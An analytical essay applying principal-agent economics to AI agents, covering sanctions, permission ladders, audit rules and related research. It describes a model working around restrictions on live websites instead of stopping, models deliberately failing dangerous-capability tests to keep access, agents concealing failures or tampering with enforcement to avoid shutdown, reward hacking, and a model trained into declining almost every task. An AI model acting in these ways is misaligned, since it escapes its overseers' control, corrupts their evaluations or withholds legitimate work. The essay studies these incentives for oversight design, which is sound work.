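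To test whether agents respond to the prospect of future resources, a researcher could give two groups the same resources for today's tasks and tell each group how tomorrow's budget will be set. One group's budget would depend on today's results, while the other's would be fixed. Any difference in today's success would then have to come from the incentive. Karlan and Zinman did something similar when they promised randomly chosen borrowers continued cheap credit if they stayed in good standing. Neither Malenfant nor Su ran this test on AI agents.

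Su simulated a long-lived agent that can earn or lose bonuses and permissions. Su programmed the agent to respond to incentives, so the simulation cannot show whether real models do. Even with that programming, changing the bonus rate, or the weight the agent gave to its future, changed the return on resources by less than 2%. Reducing its average permission level from 3.6 to 1, on a scale from 0 to 4, cut the return by 75%, because many tasks required permissions that the agent no longer had.

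### What cutting off access accomplishes

When a firm cuts off AI agents that fail, failures may become rarer because the agents do less, because the remaining agents are better, or because the threat of being cut off makes them more careful. Suppose a firm runs 100 agents built on different models, each with one job per day. Half succeed 80% of the time and half succeed 50% of the time, and nothing the firm does changes how they work. On average, 35 agents fail on the first day.

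| What the firm does after the first day | Jobs on the second day | Average failures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 35 |
| Cuts off 35 agents at random | 65 | 22.8 |
| Cuts off the 35 that failed | 65 | 20.5 |
| Replaces the 35 that failed with new agents from the same mix | 100 | 32.8 |

Cutting off the agents that failed reduces failures by 14.5, from 35 to 20.5. Containment accounts for 12.3 of this reduction, because the firm runs fewer jobs, and selection accounts for 2.3. Incentives contribute nothing, although a manager who saw the reduction might conclude that the threat of being cut off had worked. Successes also fall, from 65 to 44.5.

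An incentive effect would appear before the firm had cut anyone off, as it did in Malawi, where farmers changed their behavior when they learned that the lender could recognize them. A firm could therefore test for this effect by announcing the rule to a random half of its agents and comparing the two groups' first-day results.

The selection effect disappears if all the agents are copies of one model with the same instructions, because a copy that failed is no worse than the copy that replaces it. To gain from selection, the firm has to switch to a different model or change the agent's instructions or tools. Copies with the same instructions may also fail together.

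Containment works even if the agents are identical and indifferent to sanctions. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

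The suspension applied whether or not a particular model had misbehaved. Once it was in force, careful and careless conduct led to the same loss of access, so the signal gap was zero and the suspension gave no model a reason to be careful. It did prevent further actions on live websites during those evaluations, but an evaluation without live access can't directly show how a model behaves on the open internet.

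Su proposes a ladder of permissions that combines containment, selection and incentives. A new agent can only read files, messages and calendars. With a good record, it may draft documents, then send messages, and later run code and use paid services. The principal must always approve spending money, deleting data or signing an agreement. A verified incident automatically moves the agent down the ladder.

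The early steps limit the damage an agent can do while the principal knows little about it, and this is useful even if the prospect of promotion has no effect. But a clean record is only weak evidence that an agent won't cause rare accidents. An agent that causes a serious incident in 1% of its tasks has a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks without one. For actions that could do severe damage, requiring approval each time is safer than relying on the record.

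### When very good results are suspicious

Selection is harder if agents can influence how noisy their results are. In *Too Good To Be True?*, Espinosa and Ray (2022) study agents who know their own ability and want the principal to keep them. An agent can choose how much its results vary, but not their average. For example, a weak fund manager may take large risks to try to look brilliant.

Suppose there are equal numbers of capable and weak agents, with average scores of 60 and 50, and that the standard deviation of an agent's score is at least 5. The principal sees one score per agent and keeps the agent if it is more likely to be capable than weak. If every agent had a standard deviation of 5, the principal would keep those that scored above 55, which would be 84% of capable agents and 16% of weak ones.

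Weak agents can do better by taking more risk. In the equilibrium of this example, they choose a standard deviation of about 11 for their scores, while capable agents stay at 5. The principal then keeps only agents who score between about 53 and 72, which is 35% of the weak agents and 89% of the capable ones. A score of 80 now counts against an agent, because it is about 36 times as likely to come from a weak agent as from a capable one.

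Espinosa and Ray show that if agents can make their results precise enough, the principal rejects both very bad and very good results in the only nontrivial equilibrium. They deliberately leave out incentives for effort, so the result concerns only whom to keep. It applies to AI agents that take risks in order to be kept, but also to models whose behavior isn't aimed at being kept, if the weaker ones have more variable results. A firm can check whether they do by running each model several times on similar tasks. If the better models have more variable results, an extremely good score is a good sign.

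Agents may also underperform on purpose. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, separates what an agent can do from what the principal authorizes it to do, and treats future authorization as an incentive. Drawing on work by Bergemann, Koh and Morris, Tian notes that a capable agent can imitate a less capable one, but not the reverse. If a developer restricts models that do well on tests of dangerous skills, a model that values its access has a reason to fail those tests. Tian's analysis is theoretical and does not measure how often models do this.

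### An audit that also restricts honest agents

A threat to restrict access deters misconduct only if misconduct makes the restriction more likely. An example in *Blackwell Boundaries* (Liu, 2026) shows how easy this is to overlook. An AI agent can be honest or deviate in one of two ways, for example by reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how its work is scored) or by concealment. Each task produces one of two audit signals, A or B. Signal A appears in 50% of an honest agent's tasks, 40% of a reward hacker's and 73% of a concealer's.

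In Liu's formulas, the principal restricts the agent if signal A appears at least once in a review. Liu calculates the deterrent as the chance that a deviating agent loses access, multiplied by the agent's loss and discounted for the delay. The calculation does not subtract the risk that an honest agent loses access too.

| Tasks per review | Honest agents restricted | Reward hackers restricted | Concealers restricted |
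|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 73% |
| 2 | 75% | 64% | 93% |
| 5 | 97% | 92% | 99.9% |

Under this rule, a reward hacker is less likely to lose access than an honest agent, so a larger sanction would make reward hacking more attractive. The rule does deter concealment, but concealment raises the chance of losing access by 23 percentage points with one task and only 3 with five, because longer reviews restrict almost everyone. In Liu's verbal description, the principal reacts to signal B instead, which deters reward hacking but encourages concealment.

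The example therefore does not show that the audit deters both kinds of misconduct. Liu's main theorems, which concern when one monitoring system can reproduce the information in another, do not depend on the example.

A different rule using the same signals would work. Suppose the principal reviews 100 tasks and restricts the agent's access unless signal A appears between 45 and 60 times. If each agent behaves the same way throughout the review, this rule would restrict about 15% of honest agents, 82% of reward hackers and over 99% of concealers. Here too, the principal is right to distrust both very low and very high counts, because one kind of misconduct makes signal A rarer and the other makes it more common.

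### Giving an agent something to lose

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that sanctions designed for people will work on AI agents. Fines and prison deter people because people value money and freedom, but AI agents value neither by default. Developers might be able to build agents that do, but Kolt argues that this could backfire. An agent that cares about its own resources has a conflict of interest with the person it works for, and one that cares about its freedom has a reason to resist being shut down.

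In the running example, the threat of losing access produces effort only if access is worth at least 10 to the agent. That same value gives the agent a reason to resist the cut. After a failure, it may be able to keep access by hiding the failure or tampering with the system that enforces the cut. An attempt that succeeds one time in five is worth at least 2 to the agent, so it will try if it gives up less than 2 by doing so.

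With the faulty tests from earlier, access must be worth 14.3, and an attempt to keep it is worth 2.9. A noisier signal thus requires a larger threat, which gives the agent more reason to evade it. An agent that worked but was unlucky has just as much reason to do so. The principal can offset this temptation through containment, which makes evasion harder.

Su accepts that an agent with a reason to value continued operation also has a reason to avoid termination. Su proposes safeguards including few permissions at the start, checks that do not rely on the agent's own account, and the power to reset the agent without negotiating with it. However, an agent that expects frequent resets has less to lose from termination, so resets also weaken the incentive that continued operation provides.

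Kolt's other objection is that many failures of AI agents come from a lack of competence rather than motivation. A customer service agent that misstates a company's policy in an unfamiliar situation may not be shirking. Su's results fit this view, since extra resources solved the remaining scheduling tasks and the threat did not. Taking away computing power is the wrong response if an agent failed because it had too little.

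Kolt also points out that shutting down an agent may disrupt important work that depends on it. This makes the threat of shutdown less credible, as when a lender would rather relent than punish a borrower. The problem does not arise in the same way when the sanction falls on the company that supplies the agent, because a company already values money and reputation. Kolt calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents' activities more visible and establish who is liable for harm.

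### Whether agency models fit AI

Researchers have debated whether principal-agent theory is useful for understanding the risks from more advanced AI. In 2019, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which AI systems pursue goals that differ somewhat from people's and gradually gain influence. The economist Robin Hanson objected that this scenario was an agency problem with implausibly large losses, because researchers who study such problems usually find that agents earn modest rents.

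Christiano thinks the scenario could arise from ordinary rents. AI systems could earn these on many tasks and later use the accumulated wealth or influence in ways that harm people. Agency models estimate how much an agent can earn from a task, but not what it will do with its earnings.

The size of those rents is also unclear. They tend to be larger when work is hard to monitor, while competition among AI systems that anyone can copy cheaply might make them smaller. But competition does not necessarily eliminate them, because an AI agent that must have something to lose would earn a rent however many copies were available, like the workers in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model.

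A more basic difficulty is that most agency models assume the principal knows every action the agent could take. The model with two choices, work and shirk, cannot represent an agent that finds an unexpected way around a restriction, as Claude did in Anthropic's evaluations. Economists could add actions that the principal does not know about. Critics reply that economists would learn little from such a model, since its conclusions follow almost directly from the modeler's assumptions about those actions. Defenders answer that simple models can still be useful, as supply and demand is.

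Agency models also usually assume that someone can enforce the contract, and few include an agent more capable than the principal. These assumptions are reasonable for a coding agent whose owner can revoke its access, but they would fail for a system that could prevent its owner from doing so. One reply is that people would stop using AI systems if they could not enforce the contract, but this assumes they would notice the problem in time and still be able to stop.

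### Letting a model decline or end a task

A person can refuse a job or quit, and some developers have given AI models a limited version of this choice. In August 2025, Anthropic let its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end conversations with persistently abusive users as a last resort. In tests before release, Opus 4 had tended to end simulated conversations about harmful requests when it could. Anthropic presented the feature mainly as a precaution in case models have welfare that matters morally.

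This feature is not an exit option of the kind workers and firms have, because the model has no better alternative to move to and the user can immediately start a new conversation with the same model. It therefore gives the model no outside option that would weaken a sanction. It also gives the model little protection from a principal that treats it badly, because the principal still controls the model and its access.

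An option to decline can improve the work by giving an agent an alternative to guessing. Suppose effort is no burden to the agent, and it loses 10 points for failing and 2 for declining. It should attempt only tasks on which its chance of success is at least 80%, since below that the expected loss from failure exceeds 2 points. If it lost 5 points for declining, it should attempt tasks with a chance of 50% or more. The principal can therefore set the penalty for declining according to how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer.

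This works only if the agent can judge its own chances of success and the terms don't make declining too attractive. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the terms did make declining too attractive for one model, which learned through training to turn down almost every problem. A model with fixed weights would have to respond to the terms as the prompt describes them, and Malenfant's results suggest that some models would follow such terms much more closely than others.
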